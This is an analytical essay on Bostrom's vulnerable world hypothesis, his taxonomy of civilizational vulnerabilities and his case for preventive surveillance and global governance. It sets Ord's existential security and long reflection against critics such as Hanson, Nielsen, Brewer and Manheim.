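# The vulnerable world hypothesis and the case for permanent preventive surveillance

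## What the vulnerable world hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is the claim that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless societies become far better at preventing dangerous acts and at cooperating with one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and first defined it precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Much of the argument since then has been about the remedy he described. He thought humanity would need two things to be safe against every invention of this kind: policing close enough to catch almost anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, and some authority able to hold states to their agreements.

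The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first make itself safe and only then decide what to do with its future. This proposal fits easily with the vulnerable world hypothesis, but is also in tension with it, because the means of becoming safe might affect what people are later able to think and decide.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn one yet to luck, and notes that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

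Nuclear weapons are Bostrom's example of a grey ball that might have been black. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Physicists did not know in advance that building one would be so difficult.

A technology counts as a black ball only if it ruins the civilization that invented it. European ships and weapons were not black balls in this sense, because the societies they destroyed in the Americas and Australia had not invented them. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas, organizational techniques, institutional designs and even ideologies. This makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, since more things could be black balls, but it also makes it harder to say what anyone should watch for.

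Researchers often have some idea of where a line of work is heading, but the urn metaphor suggests that every ball's colour comes as a complete surprise. Bostrom amends the metaphor himself: the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, some might be tied together with elastic, and a crowd of prospectors is reaching in at once. How much warning people get strongly affects whether they can safely wait before protecting themselves.

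### The semi-anarchic default condition

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, formally, the claim that continued technological development will eventually bring capabilities that very probably lead to devastation, unless humanity has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this phrase for a world order with three features, all present in today's world.

One feature of the "semi-anarchic default condition" is a limited capacity for preventive policing. Preventive policing means monitoring people closely enough to stop a forbidden act before it happens. States cannot make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act. For example, murders still happen in every well-run state, although all of them try to prevent it.

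Global governance is limited too. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when a state believes that its vital security is at stake. Scholars of international relations have long called this lack of a power above states "anarchy". Bostrom's term also covers disorder among individuals whom no state fully controls.

The remaining feature is diversity of motive. The world's many people and states have a recognizably human range of aims. Many act largely out of self-interest, for money, power or convenience. A few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them, and Bostrom calls them the apocalyptic residual. Fear of punishment does not stop them, so a threat that deters almost everyone may still not protect civilization.

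Since the default condition combines all three features, a large enough change in any of them would end it, at least in principle. Bostrom distinguishes several types of vulnerability, and the change needed depends on the type. A technology that lets one angry person destroy a city requires a different response from one that tempts two governments to strike first. Bostrom calls the world *stabilized* against a particular vulnerability when it has left the default condition in a way that keeps that vulnerability from leading to catastrophe. VWH could therefore be true and civilization could still survive by changing in time.

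### How bad is "devastation"?

An event meets Bostrom's threshold if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. In a world of eight billion people, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of the population, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. By comparison with the economic threshold, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression, and mostly recovered within a few years.

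Bostrom also describes an existential-risk version of the hypothesis, x-VWH, in which the default outcome at some level of technology is human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He chose a lower threshold for the main hypothesis because he wanted to ask whether the consequences of staying in the default condition are bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. He supposes that someone deeply suspicious of government surveillance would still accept a lot more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

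That is a sensible reason, but it means that evidence for VWH is not necessarily evidence for x-VWH, since humanity could lose a billion people and recover.

### Three claims that people run together

People discussing the VWH tend to conflate three claims: that the hypothesis is true, that surveillance and global governance would be necessary if it were, and that governments should start building them now. Bostrom takes a different position on each.

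Bostrom calls the truth of VWH an open question, and adds only that it would seem unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. In an interview published in February 2026, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, he said that with AI and biotechnology the world was "still at least a little bit off" from a possible stage of such vulnerability. He found information systems harder to judge, because any damage they did to public discourse might take a long time to show. Those answers are about timing. A black ball could sit in the urn for decades before anyone reaches it, so the hypothesis can be true of a world that is not yet in danger.

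The hypothesis is also hard to test. A run of white balls is evidence about the inventions people have already made, but much less so about the ones they haven't. Drawing a black ball would confirm VWH, but only when civilization was already in danger. Refuting it would require knowing roughly what every possible invention could do, so the evidence has to be indirect.

Bostrom argues that a *general* ability to stabilize the world would require both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He considers restricting research, changing people's motives, and keeping information or materials out of the wrong hands, and finds that each gives only partial protection. He accepts, however, that narrower measures could deal with particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored biotechnology companies could offer DNA synthesis as a service, so that their customers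 would not need to own the machines.

One can accept the hypothesis without accepting Bostrom's list of remedies. Milan Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, takes the hypothesis seriously and makes two further proposals. Researchers could map possible technologies to show in advance where the dangerous ones lie, and societies could try to reduce the number of people who would want to use them.

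Bostrom offers only a *pro tanto* reason to build the machinery now, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that VWH is true, so someone who gives the hypothesis a 40 per cent chance should give this reason about four times as much weight as someone who gives it 10 per cent. He does not judge whether the reasons in favour outweigh those against, and he says little about the drawbacks because he considers them already well known.

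Bostrom argues that timing is a reason to act early. A reliable system of mass surveillance would take many years to build, but a dangerous result might, in a bad case, be misused within hours or days of publication. A government that waited for the danger to become obvious could be too late. Bostrom suggests that states might build the capacity in advance and leave most of it unused, though he grants that even a dormant system would make oppression more likely.

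People disagree about what Bostrom meant. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that critics often misread him, and that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions. The commenter is right that Bostrom's claim is conditional, but Bostrom's own summary of it is broader. He says that a general capacity to handle any invention that puts mass destruction within reach of individuals would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He closes by telling readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only way to achieve general protection. Readers who take him for an advocate of surveillance have missed his qualifications, though I think most of them could point to the passage that misled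 them.

One can accept the first two claims and still reject the third, because the black ball might be very far off, the surveillance might not work, or the people running it might pose a greater danger than the one it was meant to remove.

### Safety first, values later

Ord defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would a collapse or dystopia from which humanity could never recover. He puts the total existential risk for this century at about one in six.

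He calls the way out existential security. *What is existential security*, a commentary on that part of the book, quotes his definition: "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Getting there involves dealing with the immediate dangers and setting up lasting safeguards against later ones. The risk need not reach zero, but a low risk is not enough if it never falls. At a constant 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, about 5 per cent of the time it has already survived. If the risk started at 1 per cent and shrank by a tenth of its value each century, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The commentary adds that a constant risk could also be acceptable if it were extraordinarily small.

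Ord proposes that once humanity is secure, it should pause for a period of thought he calls the long reflection. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay in favour of the idea, opens with a passage in which he describes people who are past the danger and can take their time deciding which future would best fulfil humanity's potential. No one knows how long this would take. The encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists proposals ranging from centuries to millions of years, while the 2026 essay suggests that a few years might be enough with the help of advanced AI.

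The idea is older than Ord's book. The philosopher William MacAskill was describing it in interviews by 2018, and *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the relevant passages. MacAskill argues from past mistakes. Aristotle, for example, was brilliant and took ethics very seriously, yet he defended slavery. People today probably hold some equally bad beliefs without knowing which ones. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to spread those beliefs across the galaxy, so he wants as little as possible settled beforehand, including the method for working out what is right.

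In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord says humanity should first reach security, then undertake the long reflection, and then achieve its potential. Reflection has to come before action on the largest scale because those choices may be irreversible. Security has to come before reflection because humanity cannot reflect if it is extinct, and because, in his view, only people alive in this period can secure the future, while later generations can work out what an ideal world would be.

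Ord's plan does not call for watching everybody. The policies he mentions in the same interview are modest: renewing an arms treaty between the United States and Russia, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and being more open about accidents in high-security laboratories. VWH could make the plan's first step, reaching existential security, much more drastic. If the urn holds a black ball that one person could use, risk cannot stay low while the semi-anarchic default condition lasts, so reaching existential security means leaving that condition. Strictly, this argument needs x-VWH, since Ord is concerned with catastrophes from which there is no recovery. Protecting the world against everything above Bostrom's threshold would go further than Ord's plan requires.

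### Does the first step end, and what does it do to the second?

Ord's sequence assumes that humanity can finish making itself safe, or at least do enough of that work to turn to other things, but this is uncertain. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when somebody discovers a dangerous technique, and closing when a defence becomes reasonably affordable or people lose the ability to use the technique. If no defence is possible and people never lose the ability, the world is permanently vulnerable. He allows that destruction might keep its advantage over defence even at technological maturity, when human capabilities are close to the most that is physically feasible.

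Ord is more hopeful. In passages quoted in *What is existential security*, he suggests that the number of new man-made dangers may be limited, and that technology may reach a ceiling after which no more appear. If so, intensive surveillance could be a temporary emergency measure. Otherwise, it would have to continue for as long as anyone could rediscover the dangerous knowledge, and humanity would have to conduct its long reflection under surveillance.

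Surveillance and world government might hinder the long reflection. Bostrom concedes that people who believe everything they say is on the record may become guarded and conventional, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. In his conversation with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord mentions surveillance, along with genetic engineering and lie detection, among the technologies that might one day make an oppressive order permanent. In his terms, such a lock-in, in which some values or institutions become very hard ever to change, would be an existential catastrophe if it destroyed most of what humanity could have achieved. A surveillance regime that nobody could later remove might therefore be an example of what the first step is supposed to prevent. Critics of the long reflection add that becoming safe would already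 force humanity to make irreversible choices of the kind the reflection was meant to postpone.

The evidence comes from several fields. Thought experiments help show what a black ball could be like and which remedies would work against it, but they give no probability that one exists. Researchers can use mathematical models to work out how a persistent risk affects the odds of survival over centuries. The history of arms inspections, scientific secrecy and attempted mass murder bears on whether prevention has worked before, and controlled tests bear on whether small groups are becoming able to cause mass harm. Existing surveillance systems provide a record of what they catch and whether governments ever give them up, and there are working designs for monitoring that reveals much less. Psychologists and others have also studied what people read, say and protest about when they know somebody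 may be watching.

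## The thought experiments: four ways an invention could devastate civilization

Bostrom's first thought experiment starts from a real event. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy out of nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Bostrom imagines instead that a bomb needed no plutonium or enriched uranium, and that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

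### Easy nukes

Szilard realizes he has to keep this secret, but other physicists are close to the same idea. If he asks them to stop publishing without saying why, few will listen, and explaining would reveal the secret to more people. Meanwhile physics keeps advancing, and before long an inventive student could work it out alone.

Bostrom then has Szilard recruit Albert Einstein and write to President Roosevelt, as he did in reality. The real US government responded by building the bomb. In this scenario, it instead tries to suppress the idea by banning nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. It can't tell the public why. Even if Roosevelt gets the ban past Congress and the Supreme Court, universities have to close their physics departments and turn out staff and students, who now have a strong hint that there is something to find. Some of them find it. A few tell colleagues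 to show that they know the secret, and somebody who opposes the ban publishes it to prove that the ban is useless. Government employees let things slip, spies report home, and scientists abroad make the discovery independently.

The chance that at least one person releases a secret approaches certainty as the number of people who can release it on their own grows. If 500 people know a secret, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that it stays secret is less than 1 per cent.

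The government could try to remove the materials needed for the bomb. It couldn't eliminate metal, because civilization depends on it. It could ban glassmaking and confiscate windows, but broken glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time. It could seize batteries and magnets, but people would hide some first. Bostrom thinks a government could probably find the political will for all this after nuclear explosions had destroyed a few cities. By then, extortionists, nihilists, people with grudges and people who just want to see what happens would be destroying many more.

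In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, the survivors abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass. The authorities use paid informers, police raids and constant digital monitoring to find forbidden materials, and they execute on the spot anyone caught with them. In the pessimistic version, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can put a bomb together. Even then, the survivors would remember how bombs were made, and the danger would return as soon as their descendants relearned how to make sheet glass and generators.

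Much of this depends on how hard it is to make fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. That difficulty, rather than the cost of energy, is the main obstacle to private ownership of nuclear weapons. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) uses a rough calculation to show that these weapons are already cheap in some respects. Electricity containing as much energy as a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000 at wholesale prices. Working from a Brookings Institution estimate, he puts the cost of the American B83 bomb, including its development, at about $8,000 per kilotonne.

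### Easy to use, or destructive enough

Easy nukes are Bostrom's main example of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. A technology that does more damage per use can be harder to use and still qualify.

Bostrom compares three cases. In the first, anybody could make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and the world would plainly be vulnerable. In the second, five semi-skilled people would need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes. He thinks this might not make civilization vulnerable, because most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous. In the third, the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that could kill billions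 after being released at a single point. Bostrom calls this "moderately easy bio-doom" and expects that it would probably destroy civilization within a few years.

A hypothetical example shows why the same amount of work leads to such different results. Suppose that 100 teams try, and that each independently has a 5 per cent chance of success. On average, five succeed. If they are making small nuclear bombs, five explosions would be horrifying but would kill far fewer than 1.2 billion people. A single success with the pathogen is enough to cause that many deaths, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent.

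Fairly small attacks could also devastate civilization if they were easy enough for many people to carry out. If each bomb killed a million people, it would take 1,200 of them to reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population, though people fleeing the cities might do enough economic damage to meet his economic threshold much sooner. One person would be unlikely to build and deliver hundreds of bombs without getting caught, but hundreds of people could each destroy a city without coordinating.

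### How many people would do it?

All this assumes that enough people would want to cause mass destruction, which Catherine Brewer (2022) doubts in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*. Some groups would use it as a means to a political end, and governments might be able to negotiate with them. Others, such as world-ending cults, would want destruction for its own sake. There are far fewer of these, so other things being equal, one would expect them to be less competent and less well connected. Brewer adds that attackers matter only if they also have the knowledge and the means. Doing terrible things already looks fairly feasible, and some people want to do them, yet global catastrophes keep not happening. She infers that causing one must be harder than it seems, or that the people who want to are less capable than one might imagine, or that existing precautions work better than one might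 think.

Bostrom replies that any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause this kind of destruction, whether from hatred, nihilism, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity, so a large enough population will include some people who do. He also expects the first attack to make the idea more prominent and inspire others. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause such destruction and would not be deterred by any punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

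The physicist David Deutsch has a much lower figure. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation Joseph Walker published as a transcript, he guessed that no more than about one person in 100 million, or about 80 people worldwide, turns out to be seriously dangerous to everyone else. Neither man derives his number from data, but how much the difference matters depends on the invention. If 80 people each had an easy nuke, they might destroy 80 cities and leave most of civilization standing, whereas if they had Bostrom's pathogen, one of them would be enough to devastate it.

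The fact that few people want a catastrophe is little comfort unless we also know how few it would take to cause one. Bostrom suggests treating the number needed as uncertain over several orders of magnitude. If an invention lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the true figure is roughly equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. On this assumption, halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 per cent. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the critical number of attackers could lie anywhere in a range of four orders of magnitude, halving the number of willing attackers would prevent a catastrophe in only about 7 or 8 per cent of cases.

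Brewer's point about competence is stronger. Competence hardly matters with a technology as simple as easy nukes, but bio-doom takes five people working for a year. They have to find one another, keep working and keep quiet, so there could be far fewer effective attackers than people with the motive. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument about AI in the Walker conversation. He says that more sophisticated systems take more people to build, and that a teenager in a basement is unlikely to defeat every technology company and government together. But on malevolent people using AI to engineer a virus, he said "we don't know the answer". Past attempts at mass killing and controlled tests of what novices can do are more direct evidence on this question than intuitions about human nature.

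### When ordinary motives are enough

The other types of vulnerability do not require an apocalyptic residual. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each expect to retaliate even after a surprise nuclear attack, largely because neither could find and sink all of the other's missile submarines. Strategists widely credit this ability to retaliate with making the standoff more stable. Before then, American war plans had leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis.

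Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track, if one nuclear explosion could have destroyed other weapons over a wider area, and if nobody could have detected a missile launch in time to respond. The side that struck first would have destroyed the other and come through fairly well, or at least expected to come through. Even if only large states had nuclear weapons and everyone involved was sane, two governments that both wanted peace might each have attacked out of fear that the other was about to.

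It is also fairly close to what happened. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period in the Cold War when the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. He also cites research suggesting that better sensors, drones and data processing are now eroding nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. Scholars disagree about how lucky the world was. President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, whereas the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller held that nuclear war was always very unlikely.

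In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons, and the combined damage devastates civilization. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". He imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that the world faces warming of 15 or 20°C instead of the 3°C or so in the forecasts he cites. Fossil fuels might also have been cheaper and more plentiful, clean energy harder to develop, and the early effects too slight to notice.

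Bostrom admits that if the climate were really that sensitive, complex life might never have evolved, because the atmosphere held far more carbon dioxide in the distant past than it does now. He therefore offers a less far-fetched version, in which industry finds many more uses for chlorofluorocarbons. These chemicals hardly occur in nature, and they are powerful greenhouse gases as well as a threat to the ozone layer.

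Suppose an act saves each person who does it a fixed share of their yearly income, but devastates civilization if half the world does it. Bostrom thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough for half the world to do it, judging partly by how little most people give to global charity.

### Accidents

The last type, Type-0, is a technology with a hidden risk that causes people to devastate civilization by accident when they first use it. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the scientists working on the atomic bomb, worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered further calculations, which indicated that this would not happen. The first nuclear test in 1945 confirmed the result.

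Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted that a new thermonuclear bomb would yield 6 megatonnes, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15. They had assumed that only the lithium-6 in the bomb would contribute to the explosion, but the lithium-7 contributed even more. The blast destroyed much of the test equipment, and fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one showing that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. He uses the name "Castle Bravissimo" for the alternative history in which the atmosphere calculation was wrong.

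Bostrom decides that Castle Bravissimo is an imperfect example of Type-0. Suppose the scientists had put the risk of igniting the atmosphere at 1 per cent and had needed ten more years to settle the matter. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler might not. The catastrophe would then have resulted from rivalry, as in Type-2a. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligent AI could create the same problem, if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to somebody more reckless.

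Bostrom counts a vulnerability as truly Type-0 only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even had they been perfectly able to coordinate, because they mistakenly believed the benefits were worth it. His cleaner example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment sets off a process that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible, but Bostrom worries that their analysis might contain an error, as the Castle Bravo calculation did. Castle Bravo is evidence that competent people make such mistakes, but it gives very little indication of how often one would hide a risk of destroying the world.

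### Which dangers call for watching individuals

The case for watching everybody comes mainly from Type-1 vulnerabilities. If one person could kill billions, or thousands of people could each destroy a city, punishing them afterwards would be no use, and the state would have to find them while they were still preparing.

Worse global warming would not require such close surveillance, because dangerous emissions take years to build up, governments can fine polluters after the fact, and a few who escape do little harm. But Bostrom describes some Type-2b cases that might call for much closer surveillance. One is a "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join it and so keeps growing. Another is a financial invention that lets criminal organizations expand far beyond what the police can handle.

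In the safe first strike scenario, the dangerous actors are governments. Bostrom says it is unclear how domestic surveillance would help, and he thinks it could easily make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on their power to tax, conscript and persuade their own people. Better monitoring might make arms treaties easier to verify, but inspecting missile sites is very different from recording private conversations. In a Type-0 accident, the scientists work openly and everyone involved thinks the experiment is safe, so there is no plotter to catch.

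Someone could therefore believe that the world is vulnerable, and even that an invention will probably devastate it, and still have no reason to want mass surveillance. There is a reason to want it only if a Type-1 black ball, or one of the rarer Type-2b kind, is reasonably likely.

### Is destruction getting easier?

One could estimate that likelihood by looking for a trend. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias about an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson noted that many people in the technology industry thought small groups were becoming able to do more damage through guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes. Hanson was sceptical, and said he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these.

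He added two supporting comments to the post. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, had plotted an index of weapons' theoretical lethality. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heaviest weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. One reader objected that a thief does not pay a weapon's development costs.

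This is a good answer to people who think the world is visibly becoming more vulnerable, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose hypothesis does not predict a trend. In the easy-nukes story, the number of people one person could kill would have shown nothing unusual until 1933 and then risen sharply. Still, if there is no trend, supporters of the hypothesis lose what would have been their most ordinary kind of evidence and have to rely much more on the fact that nobody knows what inventions are left in the urn.

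Hanson also worries about reasoning from extreme cases. He thinks the legal saying "bad cases make bad law" may apply here. It is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that more government would prevent against one that more government would cause. He suspects that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and gives the policy response to fears about nanotechnology as an example. Bostrom's paper is open to this criticism, because he describes the dangers of too little governance in vivid detail but spends only a couple of paragraphs on the dangers of too much.

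### A friendly world?

Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis, and says he held it without examining it for most of his life. The hypothesis is that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the extinction of civilization near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. People who believe this can treat scientific research as good by default and ban only particular harmful products, such as leaded petrol or asbestos.

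Nielsen deliberately does not define his hypothesis as the exact negation of Bostrom's, and he sees a continuum of positions between them. Both would be false if, for example, humanity had a fair chance of acquiring some technology that made extinction near-inevitable, but no such technology was bound to come. Nielsen also writes of civilization being "extinguished", while Bostrom's threshold for devastation is far lower. A world whose inventions regularly killed two billion people but never ended civilization could therefore satisfy both hypotheses.

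Nielsen does not think anyone can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever develop. He adds that even if a cheap invention wiped out humanity, this would not prove that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. He still thinks evidence can make the hypothesis more or less plausible, and he points to fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons, whose power people could hardly have guessed before they encountered or understood them. William Leahy, an American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, said of the atomic bomb that it "will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives".

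To show how a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated with protective magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants had learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, any one of them could set the planet's surface alight. Nielsen has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry. If the chemistry is right, the example shows that the known laws of physics allow a Type-1 vulnerability somewhere, which the easy nukes example cannot show. It does not show how common such planets are, or whether the Earth has a similar vulnerability that nobody has noticed.

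Nielsen partly accepts the objection that if catastrophe were that easy, it would already have happened by chance. The Earth's long survival is decent evidence against disasters that chance could trigger, but poor evidence about ones that require deliberate design. Natural processes arrange matter at random, and so many arrangements are possible that billions of years have produced hardly any of them. A person who understands the subject can go straight to a dangerous one.

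### Is the urn a good model?

The magnesium planet also shows a weakness in the urn metaphor. The same spark would be harmless on a planet with ordinary sand, so an invention's colour depends partly on the world around it. Nielsen makes this point about pathogens, whose danger depends on their hosts' immune systems.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* uses the urn metaphor to argue for faster research. Some inventions are antidotes to others, as cheap and effective vaccines could turn a black ball in biology grey. The essay assumes that civilization would be safe if it had every possible technology at once, so that only the order of discovery is dangerous and every black ball has at least one antidote. It argues that more people should draw at the same time, since a danger and its antidote might come out together.

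Drawing several balls at once improves the chance of getting an antidote in time, but the benefit may be small. If an urn holds 1,000 balls, including one black ball and one antidote, someone who draws one ball at a time has a 50 per cent chance of getting the antidote first. Drawing two at a time raises the chance of getting the antidote before or together with the black ball to only 50.05 per cent, because the two rarely come out as a pair. Drawing 100 at a time raises it to about 55 per cent. With ten black balls, each with its own antidote, someone drawing one at a time would get every antidote before its black ball about once in a thousand attempts.

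The essay therefore relies mostly on its other argument, which is about speed. If civilization can survive for a while after a black ball appears, faster research shortens the wait for the antidote. Doubling the pace of all research would cut ten years of exposure to five. That could be decisive against a slow danger like worse global warming, but it would help much less against a pathogen that somebody releases within months. The argument also depends on every black ball having an antidote, and Bostrom allows that some may never have one.

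The essay is more persuasive about how hard it is to foresee which discoveries will prove dangerous. If a nuclear war kills billions, quantum mechanics will in a sense have been a black ball, but the physicists developing it could not have known that. Bostrom suggests that the balls have textures that hint at their colour, which may be true of a bomb design but not of the basic science behind it.

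In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim replaces Bostrom's urn with a robot exploring a landscape in search of rewards. The robot can keep using the places it knows or look for better ones, but unexplored ground may contain fatal traps, which correspond to Bostrom's black balls. It can also cause the ground to collapse on top of it by digging too much in one place. Manheim proposes this as a fifth type of vulnerability, in which white and grey balls accumulate until civilization collapses, without anybody drawing a black one. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

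He starts from a simple model in which a system needs all N of its parts and each part fails independently with probability F. The probability that the system fails is then 1 − (1 − F)ᴺ. If each part has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, a system with 100 parts fails about 10 per cent of the time, and one with 1,000 parts about 63 per cent of the time. A family farm once depended on the family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may depend on satellites, chip factories and remote servers.

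If every part in the larger system had an independent backup, the chance of failure would fall from 63 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Manheim acknowledges that engineers have made computer networks robust this way. But he argues that competition rewards efficiency over spare capacity, and that backups are often less independent than they look. Car makers had tried to protect themselves against supply failures, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. In a study of consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, 12 to 13 per cent of direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the chain.

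Examples like these show that hidden dependence is common. Manheim sets out the further assumptions needed to conclude that collapse is nearly certain. People must be unable to return to simpler technology when the complex kind fails. Failures must be rare enough for complexity to grow well past the point where anyone could replace the system in time. Failures must also spread from one system to another, or share a common cause. He adds that moderate spending on safety could make things worse, because it prevents the small failures that would have revealed the problem. He argues that each assumption is plausible, but says the hypothesis fails if future technology favours robustness in every critical field.

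If Manheim is right, the world could be vulnerable in a way that neither changing people's motives nor preventive policing would fix, since nobody in his scenario is trying to do harm. He thinks restricting some technologies and governing globally could still help. He mainly recommends doing more research into technologies that make systems resilient, and looking for hidden fragility before it causes a failure. Firms are unlikely to do enough of this on their own, because a company that collapses bears only part of the resulting damage.

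## The argument that only surveillance and global governance would suffice

The vulnerable world hypothesis predicts devastation only if technology keeps developing while the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition combines weak preventive policing, weak global governance and a wide range of motives, so Bostrom considers four ways out. Humanity could restrict technology, change people's motives, police individuals far more effectively, or build an authority that can make states cooperate. He argues that restricting technology and changing motives would give only partial protection, so a general ability to stabilize the world requires both preventive policing and global governance.

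A "general" ability, in Bostrom's sense, would protect against nearly any black ball, including ones nobody has imagined. Someone who only wanted protection against engineered pathogens could agree with him about the weaknesses of narrower measures and still prefer those measures.

### Restricting technology

Bostrom defines technology so broadly that halting its development would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere, which he thinks is unrealistic. If a halt succeeded, humanity would stagnate permanently and lose most of what it might have achieved, which he regards as itself an existential catastrophe.

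Giving up only particular lines of research would sacrifice far less. Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. Cheaper enrichment might slightly lower the price of nuclear power, but it would also weaken one of the main obstacles to building a bomb. He thinks the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder.

Bostrom argues for differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He says researchers should avoid working on bioweapons, or on kinds of geoengineering that would let one person drastically alter the climate. They should also think twice before improving DNA synthesis machines, and do more to detect disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes.

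The principle can be useful even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order of invention still matters. Suppose a weapon would arrive in 10 years and the defence against it in 30. Delaying the weapon by five years and bringing the defence forward by five would cut the dangerous period from 20 years to 10. Scientists sometimes say that if they don't make a discovery, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that a scientist whose work doesn't affect when a discovery arrives is wasting time and money, and that even a month's delay could matter if the technology is dangerous until a defence exists.

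But if no defence is possible, delaying the weapon only postpones a permanent danger. Bostrom therefore concludes that differential development alone cannot deal with long-lasting vulnerabilities.

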